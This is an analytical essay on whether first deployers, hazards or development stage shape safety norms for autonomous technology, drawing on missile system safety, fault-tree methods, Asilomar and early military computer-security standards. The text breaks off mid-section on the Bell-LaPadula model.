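# Which sectors deploy autonomous technology first, and where AI safety practices come from

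## The question and the competing explanations

Autonomous technology is machinery or software that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include guided missiles, autopilots, factory robots, driverless cars and AI agents (AI models with tools that let them act, for instance by running code or sending messages). Armed forces were the first to use some of these, and companies were the first to use others. Rules developed for all of them, covering how to test the machine, who may switch it off and what to publish after an accident. One possible explanation is that the first user decided those rules, or at least that armed forces and companies set different ones. This explanation matters for advanced AI because its leading developers are private companies. There are competing explanations, and they can all be tested against history.

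The first deployer of a technology is the organisation that first puts it into regular operational use, regardless of who invented it or paid for the research. The first deployer's habits may not last. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) recounts that the British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but thought of it mainly as a way to supply battleships with spotter planes. The Japanese and American navies changed naval warfare by using the ship as a floating airfield.

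Frontier autonomy means the most independent machine action in operational use at a given date. Horowitz distinguishes automatic devices, which respond mechanically to their surroundings (a toaster, a tripwire); automated systems, which run through several programmed steps; and autonomous systems, which have some latitude in pursuing a goal. He concedes that nobody agrees on these terms, and a fixed scale would put most older machines at the bottom. An early factory robot that only repeated a stored sequence still counts as frontier autonomy here because it is compared with other machines of its time.

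A safety norm is a shared expectation about how to prevent harm. It may be a custom, a company policy, a technical standard or a law, and the people who create it may be neither those who funded the technology nor those who first deployed it. In genetic engineering, these were three different groups. *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019), a doctoral thesis on the politics of emerging technologies, reports that the U.S. government funded the underlying research but intervened little. Private firms began turning the results into an industry in about 1980. The first lasting rules came from scientists. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes how leading researchers halted some of their own experiments because they worried that modified microorganisms might cause cancer in people. In 1975, about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and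 officials met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work should continue under specific restrictions. U.S. guidelines soon adopted those restrictions.

Technologies and practices also move between the military and civilian sectors. Spin-off is movement from military to civilian use, as with satellite navigation. Spin-on is movement from civilian to military use, as with electric power. Safety practices can move in either direction, sometimes without the technology that prompted them.

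### The adopter

One explanation is that safety practices depend on who adopts the technology. A defence ministry that buys most of an industry's output can write a safety programme into the contract and refuse to pay without one, but it can also classify the accident report. A company that sells to the public has to consider courts, insurers and newspapers, while a military service answers mostly to its own chain of command and the legislature. Adopters also have less reason to prevent failures when the harm or loss falls on people other than those who chose to deploy the system, which economists call an externalised cost.

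*White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) quotes a former president of the chemical company DuPont, who traced its 150-year-old safety programme to a French law under which anyone who made explosives had to house himself and his family at the works. The law exposed the manufacturer and his family to the danger of the powder without making the powder any less dangerous.

Leung found differences of this kind between whole industries. In aerospace and cryptography, which she classes as defence-first, the U.S. government cared about security from the start and about economic growth later or hardly at all. In biotechnology, which she classes as civilian-first, growth came first and controlling risk became central much later. Buying power also mattered. Aerospace firms, including newer ones such as SpaceX, depended on government contracts in a way that biotechnology and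 encryption firms did not, and the state kept more control over them. Leung thought it plausible that defence-first technologies would face tighter limits on their spread and civilian-first ones lighter legislation, but she judged the evidence from her cases insufficient to test either idea, so whether the adopter's identity affects the rules remains an open question.

Military funding for research does not seem to be enough to bring military habits into a technology's rules. The Defense Department funded and coordinated the early Internet, but the network was developed mainly for nonmilitary purposes, and, as Vermeer describes, its designers governed it through open standards that reflected their own culture of sharing information. If military habits do influence a technology's rules, they probably do so when the military buys and uses the technology.

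### The hazard

The obvious competing explanation is that the kind of danger a field faces determines its safety methods. Leveson compared civil aviation, nuclear power, chemicals and defence, which mostly developed formal safety engineering in the same period, after the Second World War. She wrote that their methods were very different "mostly because the problems they needed to solve were different".

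Aircraft makers identify hazards, trace each one to the components involved, and give every component a reliability target so that the whole aircraft meets the failure rate the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration requires. They also add redundancy. After an accident, they change the design to remove its cause, a routine engineers call fly-fix-fly. This works because airliners change slowly, so the lessons of old crashes still apply. When manufacturers introduced new technology, such as electronic flight controls and screen-based cockpits, accident rates on those aircraft rose and pilots began to make different kinds of error.

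A nuclear plant can shut down, which an aircraft in flight often cannot do. Its designers also rely on several independent barriers, so an accident happens only if the process is disturbed and both the protection system and the physical barriers fail. If the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply, so three layers that each fail once in a hundred times would all fail together once in a million. The assumption of independence rests on each layer using a different physical principle. Replacing physical devices with software invalidates that assumption, which Leveson says is why the industry was slow to adopt computers.

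Chemical engineers face fire, explosion and toxic release. These hazards hardly changed in nature for many years, so the industry could write its experience into codes and standards. Its engineers often analyse hazards after the plant is built and then add protective devices. Missile builders had no such experience to draw on. Their designs were new, extremely complex and hard to test, and learning from accidents one at a time was unacceptable when nuclear warheads were involved. After several early missiles blew up, the U.S. Air Force turned to system safety, the discipline of looking for hazards in a whole system before it operates.

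Two smaller details in Leveson's account distinguish the effect of the hazard from the effect of the adopter better than the four-way comparison does. NASA, a civilian agency, built a system safety programme on the military pattern after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. Its machines were similar to the military's, and it used a similar method despite being a different owner. The Navy's submarine reactor programme, which had a different kind of machine, kept its own approach while the rest of the Defense Department adopted system safety. Neither comparison fully isolates the hazard, because many of the engineers and companies that had set up missile safety programmes also worked on spacecraft and may have carried the method with them, and Leveson attributes the Navy's exception to the programme's history as well as to its unique requirements.

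Her chemical example even supports the other side. Governments regulated chemical plants less than aircraft or reactors, and insurance needs shaped the industry's approach. The industry calls its safety work "loss prevention", and the losses are damaged plant, lost production and claims from third parties. These facts concern who pays for losses, and the chemistry does not explain them.

### The stage of development

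Another possible explanation is that both sectors behave much alike and timing makes the difference. Leung built a model of this kind for what she calls strategic general-purpose technologies. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, keeps improving and finds uses across most of the economy. It is strategic if it also could create vast economic value and substantially affects national security. Three actors pursue such a technology in the model: the state, which wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from risk; firms, which want profit; and researchers, who want to do research. Their goals stay fixed, but who holds the money and expertise, how much the law constrains them, and how worried the public is all change over time.

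During "emergence and promise", the state pays for most of the research, because private investors find it too uncertain, and universities and government laboratories carry it out. "Commercialisation and proliferation" begins when private investors start to fund the technology. Start-ups multiply, costs fall and other countries catch up. Armed forces become more interested, often after seeing the technology succeed in combat, and people begin to fear its misuse. In "consolidation and contestation", a few large firms hold most of the market and the state turns to legislation. This last phase typically begins when a sudden event, such as a prominent failure or misuse, frightens the public and spurs regulators to act.

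On this account, binding rules arrive late and after a scandal, no matter who used the technology first. Asilomar fits this account badly, because the scientists agreed on their restrictions five years before the date Leung gives for the start of biotechnology's commercial phase, and they were responding to a possible harm rather than an accident. One could reply that the pause in experiments was voluntary and that heavier legislation came later.

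Leung tested the model on American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography and concluded that it performed well overall. Aerospace deviated most from the model, and she found only weak support for the expectation that firms would suffer a public backlash for selling to the state. She acknowledges that she drew the model from earlier literature and "general intuition", then refined it in response to the cases. A model adjusted to fit three cases will tend to fit them, so her forecasts for AI are a fairer test.

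In 2019 she classed AI as civilian-first and placed it in the commercial phase, which she dated from 2013. She then made three predictions, with the United States in mind:

1. The state will use tools such as export controls to constrain AI firms and researchers. It will increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security and try to stop technology, knowledge and talent from reaching adversaries. The controls will have limited effect, particularly on software, and will meet substantial backlash from firms and from the international research community.
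2. AI firms will divide into those willing and those unwilling to cooperate with the state. The industry will not refuse defence work as a bloc. Some firms will sell willingly, chiefly those that the public sees less of or that care less about its opinion, even if a handful of very visible firms refuse on principle.
3. AI researchers will become less influential over time. Their sway over their employers will decline, and laws passed in the name of national security will increasingly restrict their movement and the exchange of research. The means may include visa restrictions, "deemed export" controls (which treat the sharing of knowledge with a foreign national as an export) and review before publication.

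She concluded more broadly that China's rise and growing public concern over AI risks would leave firms more constrained by legislation and under more pressure to serve national defence.

She called the predictions conservative by design, because they extend past patterns and don't allow for exceptional events. She also named some events that could upset them. AI firms might become more powerful than any companies before them, rivalry with China might help the state mobilize industry far more successfully than she expected, or researchers might become a coordinated political force. The predictions have no dates or thresholds, so scoring them will take some judgement. They are also mostly about security and power, and only the expectation of tighter law has much to do with preventing accidents.

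### Electricity and the civilian industrial base

The adopter explanation depends heavily on procurement, which works only if the buyer is large compared with the market. The armed forces may not be that large a buyer of a general-purpose technology. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) drew this conclusion from the history of electricity while studying how such technologies affect military power and which countries gain from them.

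They argue that the effects are broad, partly indirect and slow. Electricity reached armies and navies as searchlights, telegraphs, radio and the electric firing of guns, and no single use accounts for its importance. It also changed what factories could produce. Electric motors supplied slightly under 5 per cent of installed horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919. The gains came less from replacing a steam engine with a motor than from reorganising the factory so that each machine had its own motor, which took decades. Armed forces also had to reorganise. The U.S. Navy could have used radio from 1899 but needed about fifteen years to integrate it fully, in part because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Forecasters did poorly throughout. Popular writers expected electric rays that would destroy whole armies, and an American naval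 officer who championed electrification wrote in 1904 that radio had no military usefulness.

Ding and Dafoe derive from this their industrial dependency hypothesis, which is that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. They test it by comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian military pioneered radio jamming in 1904. It sponsored research, trained scientists, pushed for a domestic industry and was the country's largest buyer of electricity. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and when war cut off imports, its industry could not make the missing equipment. At Tannenberg in 1914, Russian forces had so little signalling equipment, and so few people who could encrypt messages, that the Germans had access to their marching orders. The Germans captured about 100,000 Russians.

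General backwardness might explain all of this, so Ding and Dafoe added a comparison with submarines, which have few civilian uses. Russia came much closer to parity there. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and two of its classes matched the best foreign designs. The comparison is sensible but imperfect, because these submarines relied on Germany for their diesel-electric engines and so had the same weakness they were supposed to be free of. Ding and Dafoe also warn against generalising far from a single case.

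Other scholars draw different conclusions from the civilian lead. Horowitz thought that if commercial firms kept driving AI, military uses might spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak powers, though he also set out conditions under which this would not happen. Ding and Dafoe reply that having a technology is far from using it widely, as the long gap between the dynamo and electrification shows. They add that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. Military purchases of commercial AI will test that expectation.

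They write about fighting power and do not discuss safety rules. Still, the Russian case is evidence against expecting too much from procurement, because the country's largest customer could not create an industry through its purchases. An armed force that depends on civilian suppliers will probably inherit many of their standards, including safety norms, along with the equipment (a "spin-on" from civilian to military use), and will have to add its own requirements afterwards.

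### Five questions, and what they can settle

The same five questions apply to every case: who paid for the research, who deployed the technology first, which failure forced a change, who wrote the first lasting rule, and whether outsiders could read that rule.

The explanations imply different answers. If the adopter matters most, the lasting rule should reflect who deployed the technology first. A military service would leave contract requirements and classified files, while a company would leave published standards, insurance terms and court judgments. If the hazard matters most, similar dangers should lead to similar methods whoever owns the machine. If the stage of development matters most, the rule should come after commercial spread and a public failure in both sectors. Two of these explanations could be true at once, and the NASA example already looks like a mixture.

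Seven historical cases and two current ones are too few for statistical analysis, and most are American or British. Leung drew all three of her cases from the United States, reasoning that it led in the relevant industries and that they had matured. Such a sample provides little evidence about how a state with weaker courts or a closed press would behave. The cases are also not independent, since engineers, contractors and standards moved between them.

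The cases are limited to those with surviving records, which particularly distorts the answer to the fifth question. Programmes that stayed secret, along with their rules, can't be studied, so the sample will make military rules look more open than they were. It may also misidentify some first deployers, because a secret user can precede the known one by years. The question about failures is biased too, because it can lead historians to see an accident behind every rule, although no accident prompted the rules made at Asilomar.

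The last question is whether any of this carries over to AI. Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, found no perfect analogue, and thought that the lessons depend on the kind of AI. A system that needs vast resources and traceable hardware resembles nuclear technology in ways that a freely copied program does not.

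## Ballistic missiles and the invention of system safety

The history of system safety only partly supports the idea that the first user of a technology sets its safety rules. The U.S. Air Force paid for the early Atlas, Titan and Minuteman intercontinental missiles, was the first to deploy them, and wrote the first specification for making them safe. But civilian engineers had thought of much of system safety before the Air Force did, and one part of the armed forces never fully adopted it.

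### Pilots and missiles

The Air Force had many accidents to learn from before it acquired missiles. According to Leveson, it lost 7,715 aircraft from 1952 to 1966, and 8,547 people died, including 3,822 pilots. Investigators blamed most of these accidents on pilot error, which is a reason to improve training but not to change the aircraft.

Some engineers in the aircraft industry thought this was a mistake. According to the Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000), the alternative goes back to two papers given at meetings of the Institute of the Aeronautical Sciences in 1946. Amos Wood described a manufacturer's safety programme that would analyse designs before accidents as well as after them. William Stieglitz wanted every manufacturer to have a safety group with the same standing as its aerodynamics group. He foresaw that such a group would struggle to prove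 its worth, because nobody can show which design feature prevented an accident that didn't happen.

From 1954 the Air Force sponsored conferences with industry on the safety of particular subsystems, such as propulsion and flight controls. It did not yet treat safety as a property of the whole aircraft.

Ballistic missiles blew up often, and they had no pilots to blame. Nobody on the first Atlas and Titan projects had specific responsibility for system safety. Each designer looked after his own part, so problems at the boundaries between parts went unnoticed. Launches failed because gyroscopes or electrical plugs were reversed, steps were skipped, or managers who were behind schedule went ahead despite warnings.

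### The silo accidents

The early missiles burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, which is so cold (about −297 °F) that it boils away in storage, so crews had to load it just before launch. The National Park Service explains that engineers feared the engines' vibration would shake a missile apart inside its silo, so they installed an elevator to raise it to the surface for firing. A loaded missile and its platform weighed over 550,000 pounds.

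The designers of one such elevator considered only the upward trip when they chose its counterweights. In an exercise, however, the crew would fill the missile, raise it, and then lower it, still full, to drain it. The first time a crew tried this, according to an Air Force manual that Leveson quotes, the drive mechanism held the weight until the last five feet. Then the missile fell and exploded, widening the silo from 40 feet to about 100.

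The missile in this story was probably a Titan I, although Leveson places the story among the accidents of the Atlas F, the version of Atlas that stood upright in a silo. *LOX and RP-1* (Simpson 2006), a history written for former missile crews, describes a loaded Titan I that fell and exploded at a test silo in California when the elevator's brake failed on the way down. The Cape Canaveral Space Force Museum's *VAFB Operational Silo Test Facility (OSTF)* dates that accident to 3 December 1960.

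The Air Force had 71 Atlas F missiles in service, and four of them blew up in their silos. Simpson reconstructs these explosions from Senate hearings held in 1964. All four happened during practice loadings between June 1963 and May 1964, three at Walker Air Force Base in New Mexico and one at Altus in Oklahoma. They destroyed the missiles and the silos but injured nobody.

Two of them show how the parts of a silo could interact. In February 1964, fuel leaked as a missile rose, and the squadron commander ordered his crew to switch off a circuit labelled "nonessential". That circuit powered the main exhaust fan, the pump for the fire-fighting spray and the cooling pumps for the diesel generators. A generator overheated and ignited the fuel vapour. The fire burned wiring that controlled the missile's oxygen valve, the valve opened, and the silo exploded.

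In March an elevator carrying a missile stuck about three feet up. The crew kept a vent on the missile's oxygen tank shut because there was already too much oxygen in the silo. Pressure built until the vent opened by itself, as its designers intended, and threw liquid oxygen onto the elevator's steel cables. The cold cables snapped and the missile fell, rupturing the wall between its fuel and oxygen tanks.

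The investigators attributed the March explosion to the crew's judgement. They faulted the squadron commander for the February explosion, though they also found defects in the wiring panel and a fuel line. The Air Force still sometimes blamed operators, then, even though missiles had no pilots. Its remedies after February also followed the old fly-fix-fly approach. Crews would drain the fuel line before each exercise, and engineers designed a valve to stop that particular leak.

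Leveson writes that fixing all the deficiencies would have cost so much that the Air Force retired the whole system and hurried Minuteman into service. Simpson reports only that some people at the time thought the accidents had hastened the retirement.

### From a missile specification to MIL-STD-882

The Air Force's Ballistic Systems Division issued its first system safety specification, BSD Exhibit 62-41, in April 1962. (One passage of the Air Force handbook gives April 1960, but the document's number and the other histories point to 1962.) The Titan I accident and the launch failures happened early enough to have prompted the specification. The first of the four Atlas F explosions came more than a year after the specification, so the explosions can only have helped to spread it. Leveson's *An Introduction to System Safety* nevertheless presents them as one of the signals that led to the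 new discipline.

The specification applied only to ballistic missiles. It required contractors to analyse a design systematically, classify its hazards and deal with them in a fixed order of preference. The first choice was to design the hazard out, then to add a safety device, then a warning device and, last, to write a special procedure. In a silo elevator, for example, a drive that can lower a full load would be better than an emergency brake, and a brake would be better than an alarm or an instruction to the crew. The contractor also had to write a safety plan and submit its procedures to the Air Force for approval.

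In the autumn of 1962 the director of the Minuteman programme made system safety a contract deliverable. Minuteman was the first weapon with a formal system safety programme. The Air Force extended the requirements to aircraft, spacecraft and electronics in 1963. The Army, which was losing many people in helicopter accidents, adopted system safety soon afterwards, and so did the Navy. In 1966 the Defense Department required a system safety programme in every development or modification contract. The three services then rewrote the Air Force specification together and published it in July 1969 as MIL-STD-882, which covered the whole life of a system.

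Outsiders could learn much about the new methods. The University of Southern California and the University of Washington were teaching related courses by 1965, and engineers presented papers on the methods at a public conference in Seattle that year. Details of a particular weapon were less accessible. Boeing restricted circulation of its 1963 safety analysis plan for Minuteman and put the numerical targets in companion volumes.

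### Severity and probability

The 1962 specification ranked hazards by severity alone, from "safe" to "catastrophic". This is of limited help in deciding where to spend money, because a missile has many ways to kill people and some are far likelier than others. MIL-STD-882A, the 1977 revision, added levels of probability, from "frequent" down to "impossible". Engineers could then place each hazard in a grid, now usually called a risk matrix. A reduced version looks like this:

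| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | High | High | Serious |
| **Occasional** | High | Serious | Medium |
| **Remote** | Serious | Medium | Medium |

The result determines how urgently the hazard needs attention and who may accept it. Under the Defense Department's rules in 2000, only a service's top acquisition executive could accept a high risk, while the official one level down could accept a serious one. Each acceptance had to be in writing, so a manager could not accept a known hazard by saying nothing.

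The grid also contains a value judgement. The version above gives the same rank to a remote catastrophe and a frequent minor mishap, and not everyone would agree that they matter equally.

The probabilities are often guesses. Leveson defends this because designers must make their most important choices before any data exist, and a rough judgement is usually enough at that stage. But guesses based on a clean record can be badly wrong. In 1999 a Titan IV rocket left an $800 million military satellite in a useless orbit because of an error in generating a software constant. The programme had rated that step as low risk because it had never caused trouble.

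### A small fault tree

The Minuteman contract required an estimate of the chance of an accidental launch, which nobody could get by counting past accidents. Ericson (1999) credits the method, fault tree analysis, to H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who developed it in about 1961 for the missile's launch control system. Dave Haasl of Boeing saw its value for safety work more generally in 1963, and Boeing then applied it to the entire missile.

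To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with the event to be avoided and works down through its causes. If any one cause is enough to produce the event, the analyst joins the causes with an OR gate and adds their probabilities when these are small. If several causes must occur together, the analyst uses an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities.

Suppose the event is an uncontrolled fire during a practice loading. The following numbers are invented. An overheated generator starts a fire in 6 exercises out of 1,000, and an oxygen leak starts one in 4 out of 1,000. The fire spray fails in 10 out of 1,000. Then:

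- Probability that a fire starts (OR): 0.006 + 0.004 = 0.010
- Probability that a fire starts and the spray fails (AND): 0.010 × 0.010 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

The multiplication assumes that the two failures are independent. At Walker they were not, because one circuit supplied both the generators' cooling pumps and the spray pump. Suppose this circuit goes dead in 1 exercise out of 1,000, and that when it does, a fire always starts and the spray never works. Fires and spray failures each still have a total probability of 0.010, but 0.001 of each now comes from the shared circuit and only 0.009 from separate causes. The probability of an uncontrolled fire is therefore:

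0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.00108, or about 1 in 925

The danger is eleven times greater than the first calculation suggested, even though neither fires nor spray failures have become more common.

Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, written for Minuteman, proves that simple multiplication always gives too low an answer when branches with a common cause meet at an AND gate. (At an OR gate the answer is too high, which is safer.) The plan offers two remedies. The exact one is to rewrite the logic so that the common cause appears only once, so "(A or B) and (A or C)" becomes "A or (B and C)", as in the second calculation above. The quicker one is to treat the common cause as certain everywhere except in one place. For the silo fire this gives about 0.01, which is roughly nine times too high but errs on the side of caution. The plan also warns analysts against dropping a common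 cause that looks negligible. In this example the dead circuit accounts for only a tenth of the fires, but for more than nine-tenths of the uncontrolled ones.

The plan also accounted for how long faults last. If two parts fail at average rates λ₁ and λ₂ per hour and stay broken for τ₁ and τ₂ hours, both will be broken at once about λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂) times per hour. Boeing assumed that normal maintenance would detect and repair a fault within 48 hours. Two parts that each fail once in 10,000 hours would then both be broken at once about once in a million hours. If each fault lasted 480 hours instead, this would happen ten times as often, so finding faults quickly can improve safety as much as using more reliable parts.

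This algebra does not help with a cause the analyst has not thought of. Boeing's analysis started from a missile "properly connected and properly operated", but Atlas launches had failed because of reversed plugs and skipped steps.

Leveson's more basic objection is that accidents can happen even when no part fails. Every component of NASA's Mars Polar Lander worked as specified, but the spacecraft was lost because of an interaction between the sensors in its landing legs and the software that shut down its engines. She argues that if the engineers had known enough to include that interaction in a probability calculation, they would have known enough to correct the software.

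This is a good argument against trusting the final number, but a weaker one against using fault trees to compare designs. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide to using the method on aircraft, works through the example of a loss of steering during take-off. A computer simulated 100 million flight hours and identified the most frequent combinations of failures. After five design changes, the estimated rate of steering loss fell from 0.012 to 0.0043 per 100,000 hours. Even if both figures are wrong, the engineers learned which parts to redesign.

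The number of accidents this work prevented is hard to estimate. The Air Force Safety Agency compared two Navy fighters with somewhat similar missions. The F-4, which had no formal system safety programme, had 9.52 accidents from material failure per 100,000 hours through 1981. The F-14, which had a programme that cost the contractor about $5 million over ten years, had a rate of 5.77. The agency warned that the comparison proves little, because the aircraft also differed in technology, contractors and operating conditions. Still, saving a single aircraft would have covered the programme's cost.

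### Civilian users

NASA's safety work was mainly about protecting industrial workers until the Apollo fire of 1967. After the fire, NASA hired General Electric, among others, to write new policies, and it put Jerome Lederer in charge of safety for crewed flight. Lewis and Haug note in *The System Safety Handbook* that NASA published its own system safety manual in 1970 and stayed close to the military approach.

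Leveson found that reliability engineering and approaches from other industries displaced many of the method's most effective practices at NASA during the long period without major new crewed spacecraft. NASA had a manual, but engineers evidently also needed new projects on which to practise the method.

Other civilian users took only parts of system safety. The Atomic Energy Commission hired William Johnson, a retired manager from the National Safety Council, to devise its own programme. His method, published in 1973, drew on the military and NASA programmes but bore little resemblance to MIL-STD-882. Fault trees, a technique for drawing and calculating, were easier to copy than a system of contracts and approvals, which needs a customer powerful enough to insist on it. Boeing used them on its supersonic transport project and on airliners, and Haasl later helped to write the Nuclear Regulatory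 Commission's guide, *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981).

### The reform of 1994 and the current standard

In 1994 the Defense Department, under Secretary William Perry, moved away from its own standards. The reformers wanted the government to state what performance it needed, let contractors decide how to achieve it and rely on commercial standards where possible. Contractors could still use the existing version of MIL-STD-882 freely, but a military programme manager generally needed a waiver to require it. This change was less abrupt than Leveson's account suggests, since she writes that Perry abolished all military standards.

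This deliberate policy of spin-on failed for system safety because there was no comparable commercial standard. The Department of Defense therefore brought back its own in a weaker form, as *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000). A joint team of government and industry representatives produced the new version. It omitted the detailed descriptions of safety tasks in earlier versions, and if a contract cited it without naming specific requirements, only one section was binding. Leveson calls it "watered-down" and blames hostility to standards within the defence industry.

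The next revision, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, restored the task descriptions in 2012. It is still in force, as amended by Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, and the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement issued in May, still refers to it. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in a Pentagon briefing, also titled *MIL-STD-882E*, that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and was considering whether to revise it, cancel it or adopt a non-government standard instead.

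The military has more civilian material to borrow than it did in 1994, including *ISO 26262*, a safety standard for road vehicles. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using it on military systems because MIL-STD-882 gives little detail on how to match protective measures to each level of risk.

### Whether defence invented the method

The armed forces have a stronger claim to the rules of system safety than to the idea. Wood and Stieglitz set out the main principles in 1946, and Bell, a telephone company's laboratory, devised the fault tree, though for the Air Force. The name may also be civilian, since Leveson thinks the term "system safety" may have first appeared in a 1954 paper that the aviation safety specialist C.O. Miller gave at a Flight Safety Foundation seminar. Lederer headed that foundation, so he had spent years promoting similar ideas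 in aviation before he brought the military's method to NASA.

Stieglitz could only recommend that manufacturers set up safety groups, but from 1962 the Air Force made a safety programme a condition of the Minuteman contract. This supports a narrow version of the adopter explanation, in which a powerful customer turns an existing idea into a rule.

Engineers follow MIL-STD-882 for the non-nuclear parts of the Navy's nuclear submarines but not for the reactors. Both have the same customer, so the customer's identity cannot explain why the methods differ.

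## Military computers and the first security standards

The Air Force could make system safety a condition of the Minuteman contract because nobody else was buying Minuteman missiles. It had similar leverage over the first makers of large computers, but by 1983, when the Defense Department published its first general standard for computer security, manufacturers were designing mainly for businesses. Few customers, even in the government, wanted computers that met the standard's most demanding requirements.

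### SAGE and the airlines

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the U.S. Air Force looked for a faster way to track and intercept bombers. The result was SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), one of the first large computer systems to work in real time, responding quickly enough to keep up with outside events. Radars sent data over telephone lines to a computer, which combined it into one picture of the airspace, tracked aircraft and calculated how best to use fighters and missiles against an attack. According to MITRE's *The SAGE Story*, the project began in 1951, was fully deployed in 1963 with 24 direction centres and 3 combat centres, and cost more than the Manhattan Project.

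IBM built the computers for SAGE. IBM says that the project brought in 80 per cent of its computing revenue between 1952 and 1955, and that more than 7,000 of its employees were working on it by 1958. That share of revenue shows how much a single military customer could matter to a young industry.

The technology soon had a civilian use. In 1953 an IBM salesman happened to sit next to the president of American Airlines on a flight. Airline agents then kept bookings on handwritten cards and often oversold or undersold flights. In IBM's *Sabre*, a company history, the salesman calls SAGE "the only precedent we had" for linking distant offices to a central computer by telephone. The reservations system that followed, also named Sabre, handled 7,500 bookings an hour by the mid-1960s and cut the average time per booking from 90 minutes to several seconds. IBM describes it as the first centralised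 airline reservation system. The Computer History Museum's *SABRE, American Airlines' computerized reservation system* dates its operation to 1964 and notes that it was not the first computerised one.

SAGE also produced two organisations that later did much of the early work on computer security. The System Development Corporation, which split from the RAND research institute in 1956, programmed SAGE. MITRE, which split from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1958, was SAGE's lead systems engineer.

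### Many users on one machine

Most early computers ran one job at a time. Users handed in punched cards and came back later for the printout, and an agency with classified data could lock the machine in a vault. In the early 1960s, researchers at MIT and elsewhere developed time-sharing, in which a computer switches between people at separate terminals so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for much of this work, but some of the first regular users were in universities and research companies.

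Time-sharing put different people's programs and data in the same memory at the same time. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997), a university had to stop one program from overwriting another but did not much mind if users could read each other's files. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls an even more relaxed attitude at the System Development Corporation, where he started as a trainee in 1965. He and some colleagues wrote a program that took over the operating system (the software that shares the machine among its users) to make room for their own work. The program sometimes crashed the computer, and the staff put the crashes down to college kids having fun.

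The armed forces could not take this view. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) told a computer conference that designers must treat users' programs as hostile. He pointed out that several products on the market stopped a program from writing outside its own area of memory but not from reading outside it. A stray read damaged nothing, so it was harmless to a university or a manufacturer, but it could expose an agency's classified files. Because the hazard of the same machine depended partly on who owned it, the hazard explanation is harder to separate from the adopter explanation here than in the case of missiles.

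Locking up the computer was no longer a good solution either. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* gives the example of the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which mostly moved ordinary cargo and passengers but occasionally used the same aircraft and crews for secret missions. By 1970 it wanted to handle both on the same computers, and some of the users had no security clearance. The alternatives, buying separate machines or clearing every user, were both expensive.

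### The Ware report

In the late 1960s a large defence contractor proposed selling commercial customers time on a computer that it also used for a classified aircraft project. The Defense Department realised it had no policy on this, and in October 1967 it set up a task force under Willis Ware of RAND, whose findings appeared as the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970).

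The task force concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, in which all users had clearances and worked at guarded terminals on protected lines, but not an open system with uncleared users at unguarded terminals. It expected that the computer industry would eventually have to supply suitable safeguards, and it wanted industry to see the report.

However, the report was classified Confidential, although according to a note at the front it contained nothing that couldn't be found in a well-stocked technical library. It was classified out of concern that readers would mistake it for official policy, because government agencies had helped to write it. ARPA declassified it in October 1975, and RAND reissued it in 1979 because, according to the foreword to the reissue, industry and civil agencies generally had not had access to it. A few companies had members on the task force,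 and defence contractors could obtain copies, but many designers of commercial computers worked through the early 1970s without the best available study of how to secure them.

### The Anderson report and the reference monitor

Major Roger Schell of the Air Force thought the Ware panel had listed problems and offered almost no solutions. He commissioned another study, which was public from the start. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described the main threat as a malicious user with a legitimate account who writes programs to seize control of the operating system. Manufacturers had not designed for such a user. They assumed violations would be accidental, because deliberate attacks seemed unrealistic in the commercial world, where most of their customers were.

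The evidence came from "tiger teams", groups of experts who tested systems by trying to break into them. Every known attempt had succeeded. Anderson's panel nevertheless thought tiger teams had limited value, because a failed attack might only mean that the team lacked skill, and repairing the flaws a team found would not show that there were no others. The panel therefore wanted security designed in from the beginning. Missile engineers had made much the same argument against fly-fix-fly after real explosions, whereas the failures that forced a change in computer security came from tests the military had arranged itself.

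The panel's solution was a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data or a device against a list of what is allowed. It had to have three properties, which Schaefer quotes from the report:

1. It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the monitor, the checks are worthless.
2. The system must always invoke it. If some programs can bypass the monitor, they become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard.
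3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know whether it works correctly or whether programs can bypass it.

Engineers called the software that did this a security kernel. MITRE's demonstration version had only about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions, but a kernel for everyday use needed far more. Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure minicomputer that began as an Air Force project, had a kernel of about 10,000 lines and another 10,000 lines of trusted software outside it. A later kernel from the Digital Equipment Corporation had almost 50,000 statements. The Defense Department's eventual standard required kernels to be simple enough rather than "small enough", since a short program can still be hard to understand.

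### Bell and LaPadula's rules

A monitor also needs rules to enforce. The most influential ones came from David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who worked at MITRE in the 1970s with Air Force funding. Their model gives every file a level (Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) and gives every user, and every program acting for a user, a level as well. There are two main rules:

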